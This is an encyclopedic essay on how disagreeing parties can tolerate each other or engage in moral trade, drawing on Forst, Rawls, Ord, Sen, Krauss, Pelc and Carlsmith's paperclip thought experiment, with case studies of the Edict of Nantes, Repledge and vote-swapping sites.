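# Moral trade and the merging of utility functions as alternatives to toleration

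## What agents who disagree can do: fight, tolerate, trade or merge

People, movements and states disagree about what is good, and many of them are strong enough to hurt one another over it. They can fight until one side gets its way, or leave each other alone, which political philosophers call toleration. They can also exchange concessions, so that each side does something the other values and both think the world is better for it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) named this practice in *Moral Trade* and defined it as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Finally, they can merge, replacing their separate aims with one aim that gives weight to both. Among humans, merging is rare and partial. Writers on artificial intelligence take it literally, since two artificial minds might build a single successor to act for both.

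Trade and merging take effort to arrange and can go wrong. Whether they are worth the trouble depends on how well the parties would do by leaving each other alone, so toleration comes first.

### Toleration

Tolerance has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in everyday speech, where a tolerant person is an easygoing one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent tolerates something when they judge it negatively, have the power to negate it, and deliberately refrain from doing so. Someone who likes their neighbours' religion, or is indifferent to it, is therefore not tolerating it.

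Rainer Forst's *Toleration* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reasons behind the restraint. The tolerant party has an objection, but it also has reasons for acceptance, which outweigh the objection in the circumstances without removing it. Its reasons for rejection set the limit of what it will tolerate. A Protestant town council might think the Catholic Mass idolatrous but allow it because the council holds that forced worship is worthless, and still call out the militia if the town's Catholics began to arm. Forst adds that none of these reasons can come from the idea of toleration itself. They have to come from elsewhere in a party's morality or from its interests, so two parties can both believe in toleration and disagree about what is intolerable.

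The condition about power is less simple than it seems. A group that would gladly suppress its rivals but lacks the means is putting up with them, yet few philosophers would call it tolerant. Forst agrees that restraint must be voluntary, but he thinks a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others given the chance. Bernard Williams (1996), in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, observed that the attitudes behind toleration can exist between groups of roughly equal power, neither of which could enforce a law against the other. Such groups can usually still do each other a good deal of harm, which is enough power for a comparison of toleration with trade. Toleration here means leaving alone what one thinks wrong or worthless, though one could interfere.

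Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration, which can all exist in one society. Under the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts its inferior place. Under the respect conception, citizens who differ deeply about the good life treat each other as political equals and look for rules that all can accept. The esteem conception also requires each side to find something of ethical value in the other's way of life.

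The coexistence conception of toleration needs the least goodwill. Groups of about the same strength conclude that mutual toleration serves their interests better than conflict. Forst's example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a settlement between the Catholic and Lutheran princes of the Holy Roman Empire. Agents with almost nothing in common could reach such an arrangement, since it requires only prudence. But Forst notes that once the balance of power shifts, the stronger group may see no further reason to be tolerant.

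### Truces and shared principles

The American political philosopher John Rawls turned that weakness into a test. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls 1987) uses the term modus vivendi for an agreement like a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state makes sure that neither would gain by breaking the treaty, and each keeps to it for that reason. Both remain "ready to pursue their goals at the expense of the other" if conditions change.

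In an overlapping consensus the parties also disagree about the meaning and purpose of life, but each finds grounds within its own outlook for supporting the same political principles. Rawls imagines a society with three such outlooks: a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration, a comprehensive liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, and a view whose adherents simply think that the political principles normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls distinguishes such a consensus from a modus vivendi by asking whether each group would still support the arrangement if that group became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this test because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy.

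France shows what failing the test can lead to. The Edict of Nantes of 1598 ended almost forty years of religious war. It gave the Huguenots, the French Protestants, freedom of worship in most places where they were already established, and armed garrisons paid for by the Crown. Dees (1999), in *Establishing Toleration*, modelled the situation as a game in which each side could fight, tolerate as a truce, or embrace toleration as good in itself, and ranked the nine possible combinations from each side's point of view. In his ranking for 1600, the mutual truce was the second-best outcome for both. Neither side could gain by abandoning it, because King Henri IV would punish whoever broke the peace first. Both even preferred the truce to a peace in which everyone valued toleration for its own sake, since that would have meant giving up on religious unity.

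A Catholic fanatic murdered Henri in 1610, and the Huguenots came to believe that the new government would condone attacks on them. Dees's ranking for 1615 describes the situation as they saw it. In that ranking, fighting is the Catholics' best option whatever the Huguenots do, and the Huguenots' best reply is to fight too, even though both sides prefer the truce to the resulting war. The Huguenots' rebellion ended in defeat and the loss of their garrisons, and in 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism.

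The rankings are Dees's own, and nobody can check them directly. He concludes from them that no argument or institution could have made the French value toleration for itself, and that only something like a conversion would have done so. The case better supports a more modest conclusion, that peace held between parties who wanted each other gone for as long as someone was able and willing to punish the first to break it. An older tradition, which Rawls calls the Hobbesian strand in liberalism, relies on this, using balances of power and well-designed constitutions to direct self-interest towards peace. Rawls considered any such peace fragile. The dispute also matters for moral trade, because people who trade don't need to share a principle, and each may keep the bargain only because of what they get in return.

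### The people who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a thought experiment about how much toleration could achieve if it were secure. "Clippy" is a stock figure in writing about the dangers of AI, a machine that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for the raw material. Carlsmith separates two fears in the story. One is that such machines would kill people and take their property, and the other is that their values, instead of human ones, would decide what becomes of the future. To examine the second fear alone, he replaces the machines with people, while stressing that he does not expect AI systems to be like them.

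Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips, which arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith argues that, by ordinary liberal standards, this is no more anyone else's problem than collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

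Carlsmith explains the liberal attitude by picturing the world as divided into spheres, such as a person's property or body, each of which properly belongs to someone. Some preferences are about respecting the boundaries between spheres, so that nobody steals and every exchange is consensual. What Carlsmith calls a meddling preference is about what other people do within their own spheres. Most theories of the good imply many meddling preferences because they evaluate the whole world, including other people's spheres. A utilitarian, for example, wants as much happiness as possible, and so has a reason to object to any hobby that produces less pleasure than it could.

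Carlsmith does not think boundaries protect everything behind them. Nobody may torture a child, even at home, and he would extend the same protection to digital minds that could suffer. Paperclips hurt no one, so this limit does not rule out making them. Toleration is enough for the sect and its neighbours as long as it is clear who owns what, nobody suffers on either group's property, and neither group minds very much what the other does at home.

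Carlsmith then supposes that the sect prospers. Its members are cleverer and better organised than other people, and they acquire more and more through honest dealing, always respecting the law, until forecasters expect them to be more powerful within a few decades than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard, very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources, including whole galaxies, go into paperclips. Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste of potential, but insists that it is a different kind of wrong from murder or theft, closer to one country beating another to uninhabited land.

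That seems right, but rules about leaving others alone in their own sphere give little guidance on how to divide what belongs to nobody yet. They also don't help a group that minds a great deal about its neighbors' waste.

### What two tolerant neighbours can still gain

The second of these problems also arises on a small scale. Suppose the paperclip-lovers own an old wood and plan to fell it for a warehouse, though another plot would serve almost as well. Their neighbours want every old wood in the country left standing. The neighbours own a disused wire factory and plan to replace it with a lawn they could easily do without, but the paperclip-lovers hate to see a good factory demolished. Each group has every right to carry out its plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group loses 1 by changing its plan and the other group gains 3. The table shows the result for the paperclip-lovers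 first and the neighbours second, compared with what happens if both carry out their plans.

| | Neighbours demolish the factory | Neighbours lease out the factory |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip-lovers fell the wood** | 0, 0 | +3, −1 |
| **Paperclip-lovers spare the wood** | −1, +3 | +2, +2 |

Mutual toleration is the top left cell. Without an agreement, the two groups will end up there, because each does better by 1 if it sticks to its own plan, whatever the other does. But both prefer the bottom right cell, where the wood and the factory both survive. They can reach it if each makes its concession conditional on the other's and has some reason to trust the other to deliver. The gain comes from their meddling preferences, because in this case toleration would have left them nothing to trade if neither group cared about the other's land.

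The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this clash between private choice and what everybody prefers is general. No rule for making social choices can, for every possible set of preferences, both give at least two people the final say over some private matter and respect every preference that everyone shares. The liberties can be modest, such as having pink walls, or sleeping on one's belly when a "nosey" majority would rather one slept on one's back. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, gives the example of the right to read a book of which others disapprove. In Sen's version, a prude would rather read an indecent book himself than let a libertine enjoy it, and the libertine would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more than the book. If each decides for himself, the libertine reads it, though both would have preferred that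 the prude read it.

A common reply is that people who hold rights may bargain with them, so the prude can agree to read the book if the libertine agrees not to. Few readers will find this outcome satisfying. Sen himself suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices, which would mean having fewer meddling preferences rather than finding ways to satisfy them. His suggestion works for preferences about how other people sleep or whether they paint their walls pink, but much less well when one party believes the other is doing serious harm in private. That party will not accept that it is merely being nosy, and a deal may be the only peaceful way for it to get some of what it thinks morally important.

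Bargaining theory represents each party's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number such that the party prefers the option with the higher expected value. The figures in the table are values of these functions. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of +3 or −1 has an expected value of 1, and either group would prefer a certain +2. Each group's numbers describe only its own preferences, so a gain of 2 to the paperclip-lovers cannot be compared with a gain of 2 to their neighbours.

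The no-deal outcome is what happens if the parties reach no agreement, and they measure their gains from it. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better according to at least one party's view and worse according to none. Ord draws each available option as a point on a graph, with one axis for each party's moral view. The deals that both sides could freely accept lie above and to the right of the no-deal point. In the table, only the bottom right cell meets this condition. Payments would make many more such deals possible. If the neighbours also paid for an access road that cost them 0.5 and was worth 0.5 to the paperclip-lovers, the result would be +2.5 and +1.5, again better for both than no deal. The Pareto criterion doesn't favour either division, and Ord leaves the choice to negotiation.

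How much a party can demand in a negotiation depends on its bargaining power, meaning what it could secure or damage without a deal. Suppose that without a deal there would be a feud, which would lower the paperclip-lovers' utility by 1 and the neighbours' by 5. The neighbours would then gain by signing an agreement that left them at −4, even though they would have been at 0 if left in peace. A bargain can therefore be a Pareto improvement over war and still leave the weaker side worse off than toleration would have.

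Knowing that both parties signed a deal is therefore not enough to judge it. We also need to know how much it gives each party beyond what they would have had if the other had left them alone, and how it affects people outside the deal. Ord leaves outsiders until the end of his paper and first counts gains only by the views of those who trade. The families who live beside the wire factory had no part in the deal, and they may have been looking forward to the lawn.

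## Two friends exchange a diet for a donation

Ord begins with a deal between two close friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He enjoys many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat, which he finds a little more convenient. He is a contractualist, meaning that he bases morality on principles people could agree to live by, and so he thinks animals don't matter morally. Each is a little frustrated with the other, since Paul could easily give up meat and Victoria gives only about $100 a year to the poor. They have left each other alone until now, but they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they will ask each other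 how well they are keeping to it.

Paul would not give up meat for the sake of animals, but he thinks it well worth the inconvenience if Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to the poor in return. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1 per cent of her income for that reason alone. She agrees because, for a modest sum, she roughly doubles what she achieves for animals. Both therefore prefer the deal to merely tolerating each other.

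The deal works because each friend gives up little to provide something the other values. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, compares this with comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by specialising in whatever they can produce at the lowest relative cost. In his example, a vegetarian gives up proprietary software for a year and a campaigner for open-source software gives up meat. Each can make the concession easily because they are indifferent to the other's cause. Pelc argues that if everyone cared about a single issue of their own and there were no transaction costs, people could satisfy their moral views as fully as if they all agreed. Real disagreements seldom meet these conditions. When politics has divided people into two camps that disagree on every subject, it is hard to find a concession that one side values and the other can make without regret.

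### Pure and mixed trades

Under Ord's definition, a trade counts as a moral trade only if the parties' moral disagreement makes it possible. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the world is better for it, but this isn't a moral trade because it depends on their different needs. Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties regard the result as morally better. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, although each makes a small personal sacrifice. Other moral trades are mixed. For example, Victoria might pay a stranger to stop eating meat, which she would regard as a moral improvement, while the stranger would benefit from the money.

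Krauss (2019), in *Moral Market Design*, designs a market for mixed trades, in which buyers would pay sellers to stop doing things that the buyers think wrong and the sellers think morally neutral. Krauss treats meat-eaters' freedom to eat meat as a legal entitlement they can sell. A meat-eater who values it at $50, and could sell it to a vegetarian for $100, in effect loses $50 by keeping it.

Ord's definition is broad enough to include people whose moral views differ only in whom they favour, such as two mothers who each believe that a parent should put her own family first. Pelc prefers a narrower one, which requires each party to care about what the other believes and does. In his example, a Jewish and a Christian colleague cover each other's shifts on their holy days. Neither wants the other to change, because without the difference neither could get the day off. Pelc classes this as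 ordinary trade. He argues that moral traders would always rather the other side came round to their view. Victoria would presumably prefer a friend who cared about animals to one who abstains in return for a donation. She and Paul meet both definitions. Pelc's definition makes what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference a condition of moral trade. It therefore suits a comparison with toleration, which also requires an objection.

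### When no option suits both sides

An option on Ord's graph of possible deals is Pareto optimal if no other option is better by one view and at least as good by the other. Four of the options he draws are Pareto optimal, but two of them are worse than no deal by one of the views, so one party would refuse them. A neutral onlooker would hope the parties choose one of the other two.

Sometimes every option is worse than no deal for at least one person. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. They would achieve much more by working together on either project, but each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. They could take turns if the choice came up every week, or toss a coin if it came up only once. Suppose the two people are Victoria and Paul, and their views give the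 options these invented scores.

| Option | Victoria's view | Paul's view |
|---|---|---|
| Work separately (no deal) | 4 | 4 |
| Both work on Victoria's project | 10 | 3 |
| Both work on Paul's project | 3 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between the two projects | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Both work on Victoria's project, and she redirects $200 to Paul's charity | 8 | 7 |

Each joint project, if chosen for certain, would lower one friend's score from 4 to 3, so that friend would refuse it. Tossing a fair coin to choose the project gives each of them an even chance of 10 or 3, an expected score of 6.5, so both should agree to the toss. A biased coin can also work. If *p* is the chance that they end up on Victoria's project, her expected score is 3 + 7*p* and Paul's is 10 − 7*p*. Both scores are above 4 for any *p* between one seventh and six sevenths, and the friends would have to bargain over which value in that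 range to use. They would also have to trust each other, since whoever loses the toss would do better by going home.

The last row of the table shows a side payment. To keep the trade purely moral, Ord has the payer redirect charitable donations instead of handing over cash. The figures are based on the assumption that each $100 Victoria moves from her favourite charity to Paul's is a loss of 1 by her view and a gain of 2 by his. Both friends prefer this guaranteed result to the coin toss.

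Ord remarks that side payments will beat lotteries in this way unless the value of the money changes sharply with the amount. In the example, side payments do better because changing the lottery's odds takes exactly as much from one friend as it gives the other, whereas a payment from Victoria gives Paul twice what she loses. If each $100 had instead meant a loss of 2 for her and a gain of only 1 by his view, the friends could have worked on Paul's project and let him redirect the donations, so that he lost 1 for every 2 she gained.

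Lotteries and side payments both require more from a moral view than a ranking from better to worse. Averaging scores of 10 and 3 makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful, and Ord acknowledges that some moral theories don't provide such numbers. A person who thinks of morality as a set of duties could agree to a simple exchange with Paul but have no way to decide whether a one-in-five chance of getting her way was good enough.

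### Consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have the least difficulty with moral trade. Most of them don't mind who brings about a good result, so a consequentialist Victoria would value a meal without meat equally whether she or Paul ate it. She might be a poor trading partner, though. Ord admits in a footnote that if nobody could enforce the deal and her reputation was safe, most forms of consequentialism would imply that she should break it. Once Paul had gone his year without meat, she could do more good by her own standards by spending the promised money on animals instead.

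Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have good results. They won't agree to do anything they consider forbidden, but hardly anyone thinks it is forbidden to eat vegetables or give to the poor. A deontologist might care far more about not eating meat herself than about what Paul eats, but if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she has some reason to want others to cause less suffering too. Ord adds that people with a strict rule against lying and breaking promises make good trading partners. He also suggests that someone who may not lie to prevent suffering might be free to persuade somebody else to lie. That seems doubtful, because most people who think a lie is wrong also think it wrong to talk others into it.

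Followers of Kant object that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, and Paul gives up meat for reasons that have nothing to do with animals. Ord replies that Victoria's part in persuading him may still have moral worth, and that it would be strange to think a world where animals suffer less is in no way better. Societies also threaten would-be murderers with prison without worrying that fear is the wrong motive. Krauss points out that Kantians don't object to buying a chocolate bar, which has no moral worth either. If the seller is morally indifferent to eating meat, paying him to stop no more uses him as a mere means than paying him to paint a house does.

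This defence works only if the seller is indifferent. Krauss considers a woman who believes her religion is obligatory, and a man of another faith who offers her enough money to persuade her to convert. Krauss excludes such deals from his proposal. Ord's definition doesn't rule them out, though he expects deontologists to refuse any trade that would require them to break one of their own moral constraints.

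Deontologists face a related puzzle about whether a person may do some harm and then pay to prevent as much or more. Ord describes Alex, who worries about the climate but wants to fly from Boston to Paris. He decides to go and to offset twice the carbon his flight will emit. Ord regards this as a kind of trade between Alex's interests and his moral view. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) examines such cases from the standpoint of commonsense deontology and observes that adding to a harm often seems permissible if one offsets it with an equal or larger reduction. One of his examples is paying other people not to buy animal products. By that reasoning, Victoria could eat meat again if she paid two strangers to give it up. A consequentialist could welcome the change, but many vegetarians would feel that she had misunderstood the reason for giving up meat.

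Virtue ethicists ask above all what a good person is like, and for them, getting a friend to act compassionately is not obviously compassionate itself. Ord draws on Aristotle, who thought people become just or brave by doing just or brave things, even if they first do them for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a few years without meat might make Paul more compassionate towards animals.

Krauss discusses the economist Samuel Bowles, who draws on psychological studies to argue that financial incentives can crowd out the moral motives people already have. Krauss answers that an indifferent seller has no such motive to lose. That is true of Paul, who never cared about animals, but not of Victoria, who was already giving $100 a year because she cared about the poor. If she came to see her donations as payment for Paul's diet, she might stop giving altogether when he went back to eating meat.

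In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a political opponent each had $100 for rival causes, and could agree to give it all to a charity they both liked. When the causes were the two main parties, 86 per cent said they would accept. The figure was 73 per cent when the causes were the two sides of the abortion debate. In a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, in the last days before the presidential election, 83 per cent accepted a similar deal. Nobody had to give any money, so these figures are better evidence that few people object to such deals in principle than that most would carry them out.

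Pelc's results hardly support the claim in his introduction that consequentialists were significantly more open to such deals. The difference was only marginally significant in the first survey and absent in the second. Most respondents in the first survey leaned towards deontological answers, and most of these accepted anyway. Respondents who had just read a short description of vote trading in Congress were less willing to trade, although Pelc had expected the description to make the idea seem normal. This effect was strongest among the more deontological respondents.

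The second survey also examined whether trade makes opponents more tolerant of each other. People whom Pelc told that the other side had accepted the deal were slightly more willing to grant that their opponents had some valid points, or to work with someone like them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, however, suggests that trading may itself foster political tolerance. Because the deal was hypothetical and the other party imaginary, the survey provides little evidence either way.

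When Pelc asked the first group for their main reservation about the deal, a quarter chose distrust of the other person, the most common answer on his list. Only 8 per cent said they would be betraying their beliefs.

### Did you do it, and would you have done it anyway?

They worried about what Ord calls factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will do what they promised. A greengrocer hands over the apples as he takes the money, but Paul will eat most of his meals out of Victoria's sight, and the deal will last for years. Friends may take each other's word. Strangers can ask to see receipts and call off the deal if the other side lapses, so a cheat loses the benefit of all future exchanges.

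Each party can also put down a deposit, which they lose if they break the agreement. Nobody can legally force Paul to eat lentils, but he can lose money for stopping, just as an actor who can't be forced to finish a film has to pay for walking out. A big enough deposit works even if cheating is hard to detect. If Paul has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a $3,000 deposit makes cheating cost him $300 on average, which is probably more than a year of slightly more convenient meals is worth to him.

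Victoria also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that Paul would not have given up meat without the deal. If he would have done so anyway, her money achieves nothing for animals. Paul likewise needs to believe that she would not have raised her donations to 1 per cent without the deal. Shoppers almost never have this problem, because the greengrocer is very unlikely to have given the vegetables away.

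A contract doesn't help with this problem. A court can enforce a clause about what Paul eats, because a receipt or a witness might show that he broke it, but neither can show what he would have eaten without the agreement, and Paul may not know himself. A long agreement, the usual remedy for factual trust, gives both sides more to lose by cheating, but it makes this problem worse because it is much harder to say what Paul would have been eating in ten years' time than next month.

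Ord advises keeping the deals short, about a year, and making them with friends or people of known good character, whose honest guesses about themselves one can accept. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. As Ord notes, friends tend to want what is good for each other, which makes it more likely that they would have done the favour for nothing. Similarly, the strangers who would ask the least money to give up meat are often those who already half intended to, so the cheapest deals are also the most likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

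Kaufman (2014), in *Counterfactual Trust*, notices the same problem in ordinary charity. When a charity says it can save a life for a certain sum, it implies that the life will be lost if the donor keeps the money, but somebody else might have paid. Kaufman thinks good evaluators can mostly deal with this by tracking how well a charity's programmes work and how much more money it can use. Paul's intentions seem harder to check.

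### Harm to outsiders and mistaken moralities

A livestock farmer who values his family's way of life might think that Paul's new diet makes the world worse, and he had no say in the trade. Ord agrees that moral trades can have such external costs. But he thinks it very unlikely that the costs would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views took part, especially since many trades would also please outsiders.

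Research on legislatures gives a reason to doubt this. Ord counts vote trading between legislators as the best-known kind of moral trade. Riker and Brams (1973) showed formally that such trades help those who make them but can harm everyone else, and that systematic trading can leave every member of the legislature worse off. Suppose there are three parties, and each pair makes a deal that is worth 1 to each partner and loses the third party 3. Every party gains 2 from its own two deals and loses 3 from the deal between the others, so all of them end up at −1. Yet a party that refused to trade while the other two carried on would end up at −3. In this example, all the parties end up worse off even though everyone takes part, which is the condition Ord relies on.

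Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial. Casella and Macé (2021) reviewed the later research in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and concluded that vote trading and markets for votes are typically inefficient. How far this applies to moral trade depends on how much outsiders lose. A law binds everyone, including people who had no part in the bargain, whereas what Paul eats for dinner makes little difference to most people. Ord's optimism seems reasonable for deals about private conduct, but much less so for deals about the rules everyone has to live under.

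His reply also assumes that people of all moral views can trade. A person with strong convictions cannot do so if they have no money and no habits that anyone would pay to change. Krauss concedes that a moral market would give the rich more control over how others behave, and says that charitable giving already does the same. He suggests that regulators might borrow from quadratic voting, a system in which the total price of votes rises with the square of the number bought. If a single vote cost $1, one person would pay $10,000 for 100 votes, and 101 people could outvote them by paying $1 each. Krauss does not work out how the idea would apply to a market in diets.

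If there is a true morality, a trade could please both parties and still make things worse by its standards. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen systematically, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. If their views pointed away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so the problem would not be specific to trade.

Krauss similarly argues that if the buyer thinks a trade makes the world better and the seller thinks it makes no moral difference, there is some reason to believe that it does make the world better. But an indifferent seller provides no evidence of improvement, so the argument rests on the buyer's conviction. Ord's point about education and willpower shows that trade isn't the only thing that can help people act on mistaken moral views, but that offers little reassurance. It also overlooks an advantage of toleration.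 Someone with a mistaken moral view who leaves other people alone will mostly act on it in their own life, but if they are rich and willing to trade, they can pay many others to act on it too.

### Paid to stop

The last objection Ord considers is that moral trade could create bad incentives. If vegetarians will pay people to give up meat, someone who thinks that animals don't matter might start eating it in the hope of an offer. Ord accepts that this could cancel out a good part of the gains in some areas, and compares it to the way insurance makes people careless. He doesn't think it could make moral trade harmful on balance, because people who strongly believed that their offers were making things worse would stop making them.

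That reply is too hasty. A vegetarian who pays one meat-eater to give up meat may well do some good with that payment. The damage comes from the general expectation of being paid, to which each buyer adds only a little. Each offer can therefore be worth making even when all the offers together increase the amount of meat people eat. The buyers would have to agree to stop paying, and none would have much reason to stop first.

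Kaufman illustrates the problem with a house by the sea. Your neighbour is considering adding a second storey, which would block your view, and offers to drop the plan for a fee. If the view is worth more to you than the extra floor is to him, paying him leaves both of you better off. Kaufman nevertheless calls the offer extortion, and suggests that we forbid such deals because it is hard to know whether the neighbour ever wanted the extra floor. He expects the same difficulty in a well-functioning market for vegetarianism, where people might eat meat only to have something to give up. Victoria knows Paul's habits and has reason to believe him, but buyers in the larger market Ord hopes for, a moral version of eBay or Craigslist, would mostly be dealing with strangers.

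Krauss calls the deliberate version moral extortion and gives a real example. In 2005, the owner of a rabbit named Toby posted photographs of it on a website and announced that he would kill and eat it unless people sent him $50,000. Krauss also imagines one person who threatens to buy hundreds of pounds of meat and throw it away, and another who threatens to rent a fleet of cars and leave the engines running.

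He looks to the law for a solution. Some courts have ruled against spite fences, which landowners build only to annoy a neighbour or extract a payment, although a person may normally build an ugly fence on their own land. Several legal scholars would extend this principle to other uses of property meant only to hurt or extort. One of them, Stephen Sachs, has proposed a new offence that would cover threats like the one against Toby.

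Such laws would deal with cases in which the owner's purpose is obvious. A useless fence is good evidence of spite, and Toby's owner published his demand. But someone who orders a steak every evening and waits for an offer has made no threat, and may be ordering it only because they like it.

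## Cancelled donations and swapped votes

Politics is an obvious place to try moral trade because opponents spend a lot of money undoing each other's work. Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who disagree about a gun control bill in Congress. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting the bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out and suggests sending the money to Oxfam, a charity they both think well of. Each would still like their own $1,000 to go to their own side, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they make the deal.

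Victoria and Paul could trade because neither felt strongly against the other's cause. Rebecca and Christopher are directly opposed on guns, and they can gain only because they agree on a third cause.

The deal can work even if the gifts wouldn't cancel exactly. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each believe that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 would undo only $500 of hers, so without a deal she expects a net gain worth $500 to her campaign. With the deal, Oxfam gets $2,000. She should accept if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher. Even if Rebecca thought Christopher's charity would waste every cent, she would be giving up $1,000 for her campaign in return for $2,000 for Oxfam, and should still accept if she thought a dollar did more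 than half as much good at Oxfam.

The planned donations can also differ in size. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 each and he could give the remaining $9,000 to gun control. Ord suggests that donors in a larger market could name their own rate, for example by offering to cancel each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the other side.

### Repledge

Eric Zolt, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to set up a market of this kind with two colleagues before the 2012 presidential election. He called it "Match.com for political opposites" in Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). If Barack Obama's supporters pledged $60,000 and Mitt Romney's pledged $50,000, charities would receive $100,000 and Obama's campaign the remaining $10,000.

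The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) describes how Repledge would have worked under US campaign finance law, which the commission oversees. During a one- or two-week drive, each member would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. A payment company would then place a hold on the member's card, after which the member could not back out. If ten people pledged $100 each to one candidate and twenty pledged $20 each to the other, $400 on each side would cancel. Each of the ten would give $60 to their candidate and $40 to charity, and the twenty would give everything to charity.

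This solves most of the factual trust problem, since the payment company would charge both sides together, but it doesn't address counterfactual trust. A Democrat who had always meant to give $100 to a children's hospital could pledge it to Obama and name the hospital as the charity. If a Republican's $100 pledge to Romney cancelled it, Romney would lose $100 and the Democrat would have given up nothing.

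Matching dollar for dollar can also favor the richer campaign. In the example, the gap between the candidates stays at $600, but one of them gets nothing from the drive. If a campaign's first advertisements help it more than later ones, the poorer campaign loses more from each cancelled dollar, and its donors might reasonably ask for better terms.

The founders asked the FEC whether their plan was legal. One version of the FEC's *AO 2012-08 Draft* (2012) would have allowed it. A second draft of the same title would have stopped it, on the ground that a corporation may not help people make campaign contributions. According to the FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2012), the six commissioners split 3–3 on one draft and then 3–3 on a rival draft, with every commissioner voting the opposite way. An opinion needs four votes, so Repledge got no answer, and the site came down before anyone could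 trade. Ord, writing before these events had ended, presumed that the site came down because of the legal uncertainty.

In November 2015 the FEC approved the plan for the 2016 election. It reasoned that a pledge is only a conditional promise to contribute, and that Repledge would treat the two candidates alike. But Repledge never opened. Pelc reports that it lacked funds, and that its founder had put the cost of running it in 2012 at $2 million, mostly for a credit card payment system. At the fee of about 1 per cent that Repledge proposed in 2015, members would have had to pledge $200 million to cover that cost.

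### Votes for Nader and votes for Gore

Vote swapping has got further, partly because it needs little more than a website and email. In a US presidential election, almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there. In 2000, supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, feared that voting for him in a close state would help George W. Bush defeat Al Gore. A Nader supporter in Florida could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts, where Gore was sure to win, voted for Nader. The swap would leave both candidates' national totals unchanged but move a Gore vote to a state where it might affect the result. The Nader vote would still count towards the 5 per cent of the national vote that his party needed for federal funding.

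Jamie Raskin, then a law professor, proposed such swaps in an article, and several websites, including Nader Trader, soon offered to arrange them. Four days after one of these sites, voteswap2000.com, opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, sent its owners a letter threatening them with prosecution for corrupting the vote. The site had matched 5,041 people by then. Its owners stopped matching people at once, and the owners of a similar site did the same when they heard about the letter. According to The Daily Universe (2004), a student newspaper, 36,000 people had registered on the various sites.

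The owners sued, and nearly seven years later they won on the main point. Writing for the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, Judge Fisher (2007) held in *Porter v. Bowen* that the Constitution protects vote swaps, and the websites that arrange them, as political expression. He reasoned that people sell votes for private profit, whereas a swapper gains only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. California also argued that it had to prevent fraud. Fisher agreed that people could lie about where they lived or promise the same vote to several partners, but there was no evidence that anyone had, and both sites had warned their users to be careful. Shutting down the matching altogether therefore went too far. Jones did not have to pay damages because the law had been unclear in 2000.

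Other courts could still decide differently. Votebeat's *Vote-swapping returned in 2024 amid protest movement* (2024) quotes the election lawyer Michael Morley, who notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question and that a court might treat a promised vote as a form of payment.

The number of swappers has stayed small. During the 2004 campaign, the site VotePair had matched about 2,000 people by mid-October, according to The Daily Universe. A blog post, *One reason votepair.org hasn't paired many voters*, put the number still waiting at 19,700. Just before the 2016 election, Fortune (2016) reported that tens of thousands had signed up on several exchanges. One voter in Ohio agreed to support Hillary Clinton in return for a Green vote in California. The day before Britain's 2024 general election, Byline Times (2024) forecast that tens of thousands of people would swap votes,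 many of them to defeat Conservative candidates.

In the 2024 American election, the organisers of Swap Your Vote told Votebeat that they had matched around 15,000 people. Their users in swing states opposed Donald Trump but were angry about Kamala Harris's position on the war in Gaza. Each promised to vote for Harris in return for protest votes from two people in safely Democratic states, but Trump won every swing state.

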